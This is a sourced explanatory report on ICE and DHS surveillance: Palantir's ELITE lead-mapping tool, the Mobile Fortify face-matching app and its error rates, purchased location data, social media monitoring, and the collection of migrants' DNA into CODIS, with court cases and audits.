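ICE made a similar choice in October 2026, when it canceled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry platform. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that ICE's published justification gave no price, schedule or reason for selecting Palantir, and that a 2022 audit of the records involved remains unresolved. Using one supplier can reduce errors when data moves between incompatible systems, but it also makes the supplier harder to replace. Without a competition, the public also sees less of what ICE asked for.

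ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, is the Palantir product most directly involved in arrests. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed in January 2026 that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets and opens a dossier on each. IBTimes UK reports that the dossier contains a photograph, alien registration number, date of birth and last known address, and that a $29.9 million contract for ELITE began in September 2025. DHS says the tool became operational on June 7, 2025, so an earlier contract presumably paid for the first version.

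Palantir did not answer Fortune's questions about ELITE. It generally describes itself as a software supplier that doesn't collect or sell personal data, and says its customers control their data and decide how to use it. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has justified such work by pointing to serious crime and national security, Bove reports. Thirteen former employees criticized the company's growing ties with the Trump administration in a 2025 open letter.

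ICE decides whom to arrest, as Palantir says, but whoever designs the software influences those decisions, for example by choosing how to rank addresses and who appears on the map. DHS reports that ELITE includes custom code, so it is more than an off-the-shelf product. ICE may have specified those features, in which case it shares responsibility for them. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law has sued ICE for records on its Palantir tools. The records could show who made the design choices.

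### ELITE's address confidence score

According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the guide describes a "confidence score" for each address, based on data from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, and other agencies. The score runs from 0 to 100, and an officer can use it to choose between two addresses for one person or to decide which of several people to look for first.

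A score of 80 can be read as an 80% chance that the person lives at the address only if ICE has checked a sample of addresses with that score and found about four in five correct. DHS reports no such check in its inventory entry for ELITE.

Even an accurate address score doesn't account for other errors. As an invented example, suppose an officer's screen shows a score of 80 and the address really has an 80% chance of being current. Suppose there is also a 95% chance that the software linked it to the right person and a 90% chance that ICE can legally deport that person. If the three are independent, the chance that the address leads to a deportable target is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68%, so nearly one lead in three would be wrong in some way.

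According to DHS, ERO officers validate the leads, decide which to act on and share them with other offices. DHS cited this review and the tool's limited output when it exempted ELITE from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

### How officers used ELITE in Oregon

On October 30, 2025, ICE arrested a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A- in Woodburn, Oregon. She sued the same day, and the case, *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, became a class action over warrantless immigration arrests. Federal law allows these arrests only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant.

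One officer testified that ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The term could cover anyone who had ever dealt with immigration authorities, including people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens, so a cluster of pins on the map could simply show where naturalized citizens live. Testimony also established that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking," "not accurate."

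The Woodburn team went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. In a group chat, an officer called the complex "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Officers read out license plates at random for a colleague to check against a database. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. After they stopped it, a face search on M-J-M-A- produced only a possible match. Another agent testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would have left little time to check leads.

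Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction in February 2026, finding that ICE had been "casting dragnets" over towns where it expected to find farmworkers and that the team's later references to possible smuggling were a pretext. The government argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director had solved the problem by telling agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape before each warrantless arrest. Kasubhai was not persuaded that agents were following the memo.

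The order bars warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the agent first makes that assessment for the individual. ICE must also report every 30 days on the warrantless arrests it makes there. The government appealed on April 6, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. ICE can still use ELITE under the injunction, because the likely legal violation was the way officers made arrests.

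The testimony weakens DHS's claim that ELITE has little influence on enforcement, although DHS's description may be literally true. In the inventory, DHS assesses the language models that extract addresses from criminal records. ELITE's map may also show addresses that no language model has processed, such as those from a health agency's database. By limiting the AI use case to address extraction, DHS can leave out the map that shows officers where many possible targets live, which seems to be the most important feature.

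404 Media reports that an ICE official testified to using ELITE to find places where many potential detainees might live. ICE officers in Oregon thus used the app to choose areas as well as to find named fugitives, which makes the breadth of "immigration nexus" a serious problem. The Oregon evidence covers a few officers in one state, and the testimony does not establish that ELITE produced the Portland office's intelligence.

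### The shared data layer, ERO ONE and the National Tracking Program

In 2026 ICE extended this approach beyond individual apps. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that ICE is building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and has already deployed 12 AI applications. ICE connects HSI, ERO and other agency data using MuleSoft, software that passes data between programs not designed to work together. The 12 applications are presumably only part of ICE's AI, since the January inventory contained 51 ICE entries.

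GovCIO Media's *ICE Targets Interoperable Data Platform Within Five Years* quotes ICE officials describing a "data mesh", in which each office keeps its own data but publishes it in a standard form that others can use. The officials also want to automate as much of the agency's work as possible. ICE says its data strategy will make its data better and more secure, and its decisions faster. Sharing data this way could improve quality if a correction in one system reached all the others, but a false link between records would spread just as easily, and an officer who saw the same error in two apps might take it as confirmation.

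ICE is also hiring people to work with the data. *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the agency plans to spend more than $100 million on ERO ONE, a network of analysts that connects field offices with the national centers that process identity queries. The queries use biometrics and biographical details such as names and birth dates.

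In December 2026, Rahman and Gooding reported in *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts* that ICE is separately considering up to 1,500 contractor analysts for HSI at nearly 30 locations. Scott Mechkowski, a retired ERO official, told them that more analysts would mean "more leads developed and checked". More analysts could reduce errors if ICE rewards them for rejecting bad leads, but not if it judges them by the number of leads they produce. The HSI plan is formally for criminal investigations, though the administration has diverted HSI agents to deportation work.

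HSI also runs the National Tracking Program, which centrally manages ICE's location tracking across the country. *ICE contract reveals nationwide architecture behind HSI's National Tracking Program* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the program was little known until a contract revealed details of its structure. Central management could make it easier to keep records of who tracked whom and on what authority. The program's existence does not show that ICE has legal authority for each use, because the rules depend on the tracking method. Under *United States v. Jones* (2012), for example, attaching a GPS device to a car to follow its movements is a search under the Fourth Amendment.

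### Contractors paid to locate people

ICE has hired 13 companies for "skip tracing", or finding people who have moved without leaving an address, a service long used by debt collectors. Mackler reports that the companies combine data-broker records with AI-assisted research, and that each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. Together they could receive 650,000 cases a month, while DHS counted about 491,000 immigration arrests in all of fiscal 2026, according to Newsweek. The contract ceilings therefore don't reliably indicate how many people the companies actually look for, but they do show that ICE wanted room for very large volumes.

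One $121 million deal went to a subsidiary of the GEO Group, according to *ICE taps GEO Group subsidiary to track immigrants in $121 million deal* (Janoski, 2026). GEO also runs immigration detention centers, so it could profit from both finding people and detaining them. Critics told Janoski that financial incentives would turn contractors into bounty hunters. That risk depends on the payment terms, because a company paid for each address it submits has a reason to submit doubtful ones unless ICE checks them and withholds payment for errors.

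A smaller contract went to AI Solutions 87, a company that advertised "bounty hunter AI agents". Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* reports that the contract covers automated skip tracing and network mapping, a way of looking for a person through relatives and associates. Those people may be citizens whom ICE has no reason to investigate.

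### Social media monitoring

ICE bought social media tools well before 2025. In a purchase document that ICE (2023) released to EPIC, HSI sought 100 licenses for SocialNet, each allowing at least 250 queries a day, for a total of at least 25,000. SocialNet gathers public posts and connects aliases that seem to belong to one person. This is also record linking, but often with less information to match, because an online account may have no real name or birth date.

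ICE plans to have nearly 30 contractors monitor platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Reddit around the clock for deportation leads. A draft work statement from ICE (2025), apparently for the same operation, assigned 12 of them to its National Criminal Analysis and Targeting Center, including 10 ordinary analysts. ICE has also bought access to an AI platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day.

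Mackler objects that 30 people can't meaningfully review 8 billion posts. ICE could reply that software will select the few worth reading, but then the result depends on how well it selects, and jokes, quotations and slang in other languages are easy to misread. If the software processed 8 billion posts a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 8,000 false leads a day, or about 267 for each of 30 contractors. ICE could search far fewer posts, and the true error rate may be higher or lower.

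Mackler reports that CBP uses a similar tool that scans posts for "sentiment and emotion" to generate leads. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program uses AI to find foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, so it can cancel their visas. Mackler calls the March 2025 arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, an early test of the program. But Khalil was already prominent enough that officials could have identified him from news coverage, so the case is better evidence of how the government treats political speech than of what the software can find.

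### Buying data instead of requesting it

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Data brokers sell similar information collected from smartphone apps and online advertising. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to these purchases because the broker sells the data voluntarily and the phone's owner agreed to share it with an app. Privacy advocates answer that someone who lets a weather app see their location has not agreed to let ICE follow them. *Carpenter* did not decide whether buying location data counts as a search.

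Purchases can also avoid the rules on sharing between governments. The Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies disclose, but it does not generally stop a private company from selling its own records. ICE needs authority under the tax code to get an address from the IRS, but a broker may sell it the same address from a credit or utility file. Likewise, a state can forbid its agencies to share data with ICE and still have no control over a broker that got similar records elsewhere. The Privacy Act's notice rules apply only after ICE has bought the records and put them into a system that it searches by name.

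In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters a $125 million data and analytics deal, according to *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026). ICE had earlier withdrawn a plan to give the company a five-year deal of the same value without competition. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) traces the work to a contract from six years earlier that became a building block of DHS's surveillance.

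In a 2025 request for information, ICE expressed interest in a service that could continuously monitor a million people or entities and identify possible crime and fraud "before crime and fraud can materialize", according to FedScoop's *ICE seeks proprietary data and tech*. Continuous monitoring would repeat any error in linking records each time the data changed, and most of the people it covered might never commit a crime.

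ICE can use location data to find people whose names it doesn't know. With Locate X, a tool on HSI's 2024 list, an investigator draws a boundary around a place and sees which mobile devices were there. If the data also shows where a device is at night, the investigator can infer its owner's home address. The search includes every phone in the area that shared its location, so a search around a church or workplace would mostly find people who are not targets.

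In September 2023, before the current expansion, the DHS inspector general reported that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought and used commercial location data without first completing the privacy impact assessments required by law. The auditors found shared accounts and passwords, and supervisors who did not review search records. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused, saying the data filled gaps in investigations and produced leads that might otherwise stay hidden, so the recommendation was still open when the audit came out. The auditors also called for a department-wide policy on commercial location data because each agency had been setting its own rules.

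Eight months later, HSI's list still included instructions for requesting access to Locate X. This suggests that ICE remained interested in the tool after the audit, though it does not prove that anyone used it or that ICE's subscription was active. In 2026, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives canceled its contract for Webloc, a similar product, after scrutiny from Congress. Biometric Update reports that ICE continued to explore commercial advertising and location data.

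## Facial recognition in the field: accuracy tests and recorded errors

Location data can lead ICE officers to a place, but they still have to identify the people there. Since 2025 they have increasingly used Mobile Fortify, a face-matching phone app that ICE and CBP share, to do this. The app's value depends on how often it names the wrong person. ICE does not report this rate in its AI inventory entry, so outsiders have to estimate it from laboratory tests and the few errors revealed in court.

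### How a face search produces a name

A one-to-many search starts with a probe, which is a photograph of an unknown person. In the simplest design, the software compares the probe's template (its string of numbers) with every template in the database, or gallery, and produces a candidate list ranked from the highest similarity score down.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software for developers around the world. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), similarity scores are not probabilities, and each developer chooses its own scale.

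An operator can have the system return a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, as police investigators traditionally have, and leave a human to examine them. Or the operator can set a threshold, so that the system returns only candidates who score at or above it. NIST measures two kinds of error:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. Every such candidate is a wrong name.
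- The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold.

In the simplest design, the false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the size of the gallery:

false positive identification rate ≈ number of people in the gallery × false match rate for one pair

NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then has about a 20% chance of returning a wrong name (20,000 ÷ 100,000), while the same search for a man has a 0.8% chance. Women get far more false matches even though they are a minority of the gallery. Multiplying gallery size by the false match rate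 doesn't work for every product, because some developers adjust the scores or use a search index that keeps the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. A database of hundreds of millions of faces therefore doesn't necessarily produce many false matches, but only a test of the actual system can show whether it does.

### From an error rate to a number of wrong names

Suppose officers scan 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom are not in the database. The false positive rate applies to those 20,000. At a rate of 0.3%, the searches return 60 wrong names, and at 3% they return 600. The 0.3% rate is a common benchmark, which ROC, a face recognition company, used to compare the miss rates of the leading algorithms in NIST's mugshot tests. The 3% rate is an assumption about what might happen in worse conditions.

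If the app always returned its best candidate, it would give a wrong name for all 20,000 people who were not in the database. NIST puts the false positive rate of a search without a threshold at 100%. Assuming the software identified nearly everyone who was in the database, about one name in five would be wrong, compared with fewer than one in 100 at the 3% rate.

The number of wrong names also depends on the share of people scanned who have no photograph on file. Nearly every passenger at an airport gate has one, but people on a city street include citizens who have never applied for a visa or a passport. If 80% of the people scanned had no photograph on file, a 0.3% rate would produce 240 wrong names instead of 60.

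### NIST's results

The best algorithms are very accurate on good photographs. In 2023, one from the company Idemia scored 99.88% in a mugshot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. NEC, the Japanese company that developed Mobile Fortify, came first when the two photographs were taken at least 12 years apart, which helps when the only photograph on file comes from an old visa application. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests and had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

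False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. NIST ran searches with 858,098 good-quality photographs, similar to those on visa applications, against a gallery of about 350,000 adults photographed at border crossings. It set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the gallery returned a wrong name. At that setting, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, at roughly 40%. NIST's examples also include a 19-fold gap for West African women, and an algorithm whose rate for every group was no more than three times the rate for East European women.

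Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a false match. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a gap of about 60-fold. The gallery had fewer West African women than East European women, so the 19-fold figure probably understates how poorly the software distinguished between West African women. Age also matters. In one-to-one tests, another algorithm falsely matched strangers about once in 16,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and once in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

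NIST concludes that false positives are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, but that there are exceptions and some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. CBP's supplier may be an exception. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed out that NIST's 2019 tests detected no demographic differences in false positives for six suppliers, including the one behind CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which Mobile Fortify searches. This is good evidence against assuming that the app has the worst gaps NIST has measured, but it concerns an older algorithm, and NIST did not test the settings that ICE officers now use.

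### Why the results may not carry over to street photographs

An officer's phone may capture a face in poor light, at an angle or in motion. Poor photographs cause more misses, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes that relationship as strong. Misses can also be more common for some people than others, because a camera may underexpose dark skin and a tall person's head may appear tilted.

The effect on false matches is less certain. Some critics argue that NIST's test images are too good to show how the software performs in practice. NIST replies that large demographic gaps in false positives appear even with good photographs, and that poor ones may widen or narrow those gaps depending on the algorithm. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026) cites 2026 work by Pangelinan, King and Bowyer, which found that accuracy fell and demographic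 disparities grew when both the probe and the gallery photographs were of low quality.

The gallery, the set of enrolled photos a system searches, may affect accuracy as much as the camera does. NIST warns that its false positive rates by demographic group don't generalize to other galleries, because they depend partly on how many people from each group are enrolled. Its largest test has 12 million identities, while DHS apps search hundreds of millions of records. A threshold that works well in the test could produce many more false matches in a DHS search, unless NEC's software is one of the products that keep the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows.

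*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) finds that human reviewers' success in catching false matches varies with the algorithm and its security setting. One likely reason is that a strict threshold removes the obvious mistakes and leaves only close lookalikes, who are hard for a human to tell apart. Earlier research found that people rely more on the software when they are short of time, as officers usually are during a street stop.

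### Mobile Fortify

404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. In a leaked email, ICE had told its deportation officers to use it on people whose identity they did not know. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, DHS's privacy threshold analysis, dated February 1, 2025, describes how the app works. An agent photographs the person, and the app sends the image to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check the faces of international travelers. If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints, which the app compares with IDENT.

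The procedure calls for fingerprints only when the face search finds no match, so the app seems to use a threshold instead of always naming its best candidate. The fingerprint check helps when the search misses someone who is in the records, but it appears to do much less for someone the search misidentifies. Taking fingerprints after every uncertain match would catch some of those errors.

When the app finds a match, it can show the person's name, date of birth, alien registration number and any deportation order, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*. ICE does not let people decline the scan. DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they belong to US citizens or match nothing in its records.

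WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times. A few months later, an ICE official told a border security conference that the total had passed 200,000, according to attendees interviewed for 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. If each of those 200,000 uses was a separate search and 20% of the people scanned were not in the database, the app would have returned 120 wrong names at a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 1,200 at a rate of 3%. The real number could be below or above that range, because nobody outside the government knows the error rate or the share of people missing from the database.

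The privacy threshold analysis is a short screening document that DHS uses to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. WIRED also found that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on facial recognition before it approved the app. Those limits came from Directive 026-11, issued in 2023, which required testing for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. DHS removed them shortly before it began using face searches in conditions where bias is hardest to predict.

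### How much weight officers give a match

According to critics of ICE in Congress, the agency has told lawmakers that a Mobile Fortify result is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. The senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said in a statement carried by Common Dreams that this means an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. DHS has not released a policy on the app that would confirm or correct this account.

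Other parts of DHS are more cautious. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) points out that CBP, which developed the app with NEC's technology, does not treat a face match as definitive. When there is a problem with a match, CBP and the Transportation Security Administration check the person's federal identity documents.

ICE can reasonably look for more evidence than a birth certificate, which has no photograph and could belong to somebody else, but that doesn't make the app's result conclusive. Even a correct match only shows which record belongs to the person, and that record may still list a naturalized citizen as a foreigner.

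### The misidentification in Oregon

The best-documented error comes from testimony about a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that a CBP official described scanning a detained woman with Mobile Fortify and getting two different names, both wrong. The woman appears to be M-J-M-A-, whose arrest led to the class action over ICE's warrantless arrests.

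The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability* gives more of the testimony. The woman was in handcuffs, and the agent moved her head between the two photographs. The first scan gave a "maybe" match to someone named Maria, and the second a different possible match. The agent testified to not knowing which was correct. Agents detained her anyway, citing the possible match, her use of Spanish, and her presence with people they suspected of being noncitizens.

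Two different names should have counted as evidence against both matches. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus* found that agreement on the top candidate predicts whether someone is in the database better than the similarity score does. The conflicting results therefore suggested that the woman might not have been in the database. The testimony also makes "definitive" hard to defend, since the app labeled its results as uncertain and the agent understood them that way.

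One case can't establish an error rate, and other cases are less well documented. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (NPR, 2026) cites Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project as saying that facial recognition had wrongly identified other people whom ICE detained, but it gives no number. The shortage of recorded errors is weak evidence that the app is accurate. People may never learn that an officer scanned them, according to an advocacy report summarized in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

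DHS has not addressed accuracy in its public replies. In October 2025 it said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In June 2026 it told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE's use of technology respects civil liberties and privacy.

### Minnesota and the scanning of observers

Early in 2026, DHS sent thousands of ICE and CBP agents to Minnesota in Operation Metro Surge. The City of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) says Mobile Fortify was integral to the operation, but doesn't say how many of the arrests involved a face scan.

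They argue that the app harms Black migrants in particular because facial recognition is less accurate on darker skin and because officers subject Black migrants to more surveillance. For the accuracy claim, they cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which is weaker evidence than it looks because it tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, a different task from matching two faces. NIST's results are better support, although they vary greatly by algorithm. The surveillance argument applies even when the error rate is the same for everyone, because a group that officers scan more often will suffer more false matches.

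Officers also photographed people who were watching them. Observers in Minnesota and Maine told NPR that federal officers took pictures of their faces and license plates, and often knew their names and where they lived. These accounts don't prove that the officers used Mobile Fortify, since a license plate search can also produce a name and address. But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that DHS had used facial recognition to identify people who attended protests in Oregon and outside the Delaney Hall detention center in Newark, New Jersey. The administration denies that it keeps a database of protesters. Even without one, DHS would have photographs of any protesters its officers scanned with Mobile Fortify, because it retains the app's photographs for 15 years.

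### A version for local police

In November 2025, CBP released an app called Mobile Identify for local police who enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements, which give them some of ICE's powers. The app disappeared from Google's app store soon afterwards. In June 2026, 404 Media published a DHS privacy document on the ICE Task Force Module, which appears to be Mobile Identify under a new name. But Biometric Update thought the module was probably Mobile Fortify, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

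The Task Force Module compares a face with more than 250 million DHS and State Department records, including visa files. The police officer then sees only an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. This limits how much personal data reaches local police, but it may also make mistakes harder to spot, because the officer can't compare the person with the photograph or name that the software matched.

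At the time, 1,220 agencies had 287(g) agreements, according to 404 Media, while NPR counted about 1,300 in the part of the program that covers routine police duties. The privacy document gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, but it is unclear whether any of those agencies have used the app. DHS acknowledges in the document that officers won't know a person's citizenship beforehand and may photograph US citizens. Garvie asked whether officers would need a lawful reason to stop someone before scanning them, or could photograph anyone they passed. The answer would largely determine how many of the people scanned were not in the database, and therefore how many wrong names the app produced.

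### Clearview AI and iris scanners

ICE and CBP can also search photographs that the government did not collect. Clearview AI, a private company, claims to have more than 70 billion photographs, including images copied from Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn without people's consent. According to Biometric Update, ICE signed a contract with the company worth up to $9.2 million in September 2025, and CBP signed one for $225,000 in February 2026.

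A collection that large is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more lookalikes. Clearview has submitted an algorithm to NIST's one-to-many tests, though the demographic test used a gallery of only about 350,000 people. An online photograph may also have the wrong name or no name, so an investigator who finds the right face may still identify the wrong person.

ICE is also buying iris scanners. FedScoop's *ICE to spend $25M on iris recognition technology* reports that BI2 Technologies will supply 1,570 handheld devices connected to more than 5 million booking records from 47 states. An iris scan could correct a doubtful face match, but only for someone whose iris image is on file, which excludes most people who have never been arrested.

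### Lawsuits and legislation

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its enforcement methods, including Mobile Fortify. They argue that by keeping citizens' scans for 15 years, DHS has created a biometric registry without warrants, consent or individual suspicion. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes an allegation that agents also scanned minors who are US citizens. In a separate lawsuit in Maine, plaintiffs accuse DHS of using the app and other surveillance to intimidate people who filmed arrests. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations, but a lawsuit can force DHS to produce search records and testimony, as the Oregon case did.

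Plaintiffs may struggle to get an order against a temporary operation. In March 2026, Judge Eric Tostrud refused to block the stops and arrests that the American Civil Liberties Union had challenged in Minnesota, because federal agents were leaving the state. Nelson reports in *Judge says ICE showed ‘unconstitutional policies’ during surge* that Tostrud still called some of the conduct troubling. The challenge concerned racial profiling and arrests without reasonable suspicion, so the ruling did not settle whether agents may scan faces on the street.

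In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify. DHS's inspector general opened an audit of the department's biometric data practices in February 2026. House Democrats introduced a bill in January 2026 to bar mobile biometric apps away from ports of entry, which would end most of ICE's use of Mobile Fortify. 404 Media reports that legislation from six Democrats would also eliminate the local police version. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

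## DNA taken from migrants: what the collection figures show

Immigration officers also take DNA from many of the people they detain. The results take months, so officers can't use them to decide whom to arrest, as they can with a face scan. The DNA profiles go into the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), a database the FBI uses to compare them with DNA from crime scenes. By December 2025, the part of CODIS for detained noncitizens held 3,345,692 profiles, according to the August 2026 update of *Raiding the Genome* (2024), a report by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. In August 2016 it held 23,212.

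### From the cheek swab to a match

An officer rubs a swab from an FBI kit inside the person's cheek, seals it in an envelope and mails it to the FBI with a form. The FBI's laboratory extracts the DNA and examines 20 places, called loci, where a short genetic sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. Everyone has two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so a profile is essentially a list of 40 numbers. CODIS compares it with profiles from crime scenes, missing-person cases and unidentified remains, including profiles from evidence that police collect years later.

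A full DNA match is much stronger evidence than a face match. Suppose, as an invented example, that one stranger in ten would match a given person at any one locus. The chance of a stranger matching at all 20 loci is then one in 100 billion billion, so a search of 20 million profiles would almost never return a stranger. But if a damaged crime-scene sample had only seven readable loci, the chance would be one in 10 million, and the same search would return about two strangers.

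A DNA match gives investigators a lead. Under the Maryland law that the Supreme Court reviewed in 2013, police who found a match had to get a warrant for a second sample, and only that sample was admissible at trial, according to EPIC. A second test can catch a mislabeled swab but not a coincidental match, because the same person's DNA would match again.

The 20 loci reveal little about a person's health or appearance. However, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Dana Briggs and three other protesters filed against DHS and the FBI, cites research suggesting that the loci allow some inferences about ancestry and medical traits. The swab contains the person's whole genome, and the FBI keeps both the swab and the profile indefinitely. Federal law restricts disclosure mainly to law enforcement identification, court proceedings and criminal defense, so the protesters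 overstate their case when they allege that the law sets no limits on further analysis. But those restrictions could change while the FBI still has the swab.

### The 2005 Act and the 2020 rule

Congress at first limited federal DNA collection largely to people convicted of serious violent crimes. The DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005 let the attorney general extend it to anyone federal officers arrest, and to "non-United States persons" they detain. That term excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. Officers may take their DNA only in connection with a criminal arrest, charge or conviction.

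A Justice Department regulation made collection mandatory from 2009, but it let DHS exempt detainees when sampling them would take too many resources. DHS used this exemption from 2010 until the Justice Department removed it in March 2020. CBP had extended its program nationwide by December 2020, according to GAO's *DNA Collections* (2023). That month, ICE ordered its officers to take DNA from nearly everyone in custody. The regulation still generally exempts noncitizens who are lawfully present, people held at a port of entry without further detention or proceedings, and people intercepted at sea.

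Refusing to give a DNA sample is a federal misdemeanor. In 2021 ICE told its officers that it knew of no refusal case that prosecutors had accepted, but WIRED found two from 2025. In one, ICE arrested Hugo Moreno-Mendez after he arrived for a probation appointment in Waco, Texas, and he then refused three officers' requests for a swab. A magistrate judge convicted him in August 2025 and sentenced him to time served.

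### How many profiles came from ICE

The detainee index, where the FBI stores DNA profiles from immigration custody, grew by 995,123 profiles in 2025. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology calculates that detainee profiles now make up more than 17% of the "offender" index that police search, compared with about 0.2% before the 2020 rule. The national system, CODIS, also held more than 6.1 million arrestee profiles in November 2025, according to Criminal Legal News. When those are included, detainees make up about 13% of all known people in CODIS.

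The FBI does not say which agency supplied each profile, and ICE has refused to release its figures. The Georgetown researchers therefore estimated ICE's contribution by subtracting CBP's from the total. CBP's records show that it sent DNA from about 75,215 people in 2025, so ICE may have supplied as many as 919,908 profiles.

ICE's true total is probably much lower than 919,908, which would mean about 2,500 samples a day. WIRED reports that arrests were only climbing toward 1,500 a day in July 2026. Delays at the FBI may explain much of the difference. Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* reports that the FBI had 1.8 million unprocessed samples at the end of fiscal 2024, so many of the profiles it added in 2025 could have come from swabs that CBP took earlier.

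CBP's records may also be incomplete. They show samples from at least 1.36 million people between October 2020 and the end of 2024, but by then the detainee index held about 2.35 million profiles. Subtracting the first figure from the second would also attribute nearly a million profiles to ICE, but CBP was collecting samples more than 12 times as fast as ICE in that period. Repeat samples from the same people might explain part of the gap. The FBI's total is good evidence of rapid growth, but not of how much of that growth came from ICE.

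The same backlog may inflate the Georgetown projection that DHS could have supplied over a third of the offender index by 2030. The projection assumes that collection continues at the 2025 pace, which is too high if the FBI was partly catching up on old samples that year.

### Children and US citizens in CBP's records

In early 2025 CBP released spreadsheets listing the people whose DNA it had sent to the FBI. The spreadsheets list more than 133,000 children and teenagers, including a 4-year-old, according to Mehrotra in *The US Is Storing Migrant Children's DNA in a Criminal Database*. CBP's policy excludes children under 14 from CODIS collection, although Wyden (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote that officers appear to have some discretion. Officers had linked only five of the children under 14 in the spreadsheets to criminal charges, according to Latin Times.

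Newer records list 492 children under 14 whose DNA CBP sent to a criminal database between January 2025 and January 2026. They include 21 five-year-olds and a four-year-old whom officers in El Paso returned to Mexico. DHS responded by pointing to a separate program that tests family relationships, but that doesn't explain why CBP sent the children's DNA to the criminal database.

The spreadsheets also include about 2,000 people whom CBP recorded as US citizens. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology's *Raiding the U.S. Citizen Genome* (2025) gives a range of 1,947 to 2,131 because CBP had redacted the details that would show which entries belonged to the same person. The higher count comes from merging only consecutive identical entries. The lower count comes from correcting typing errors, then grouping entries by age, place, date and other details.

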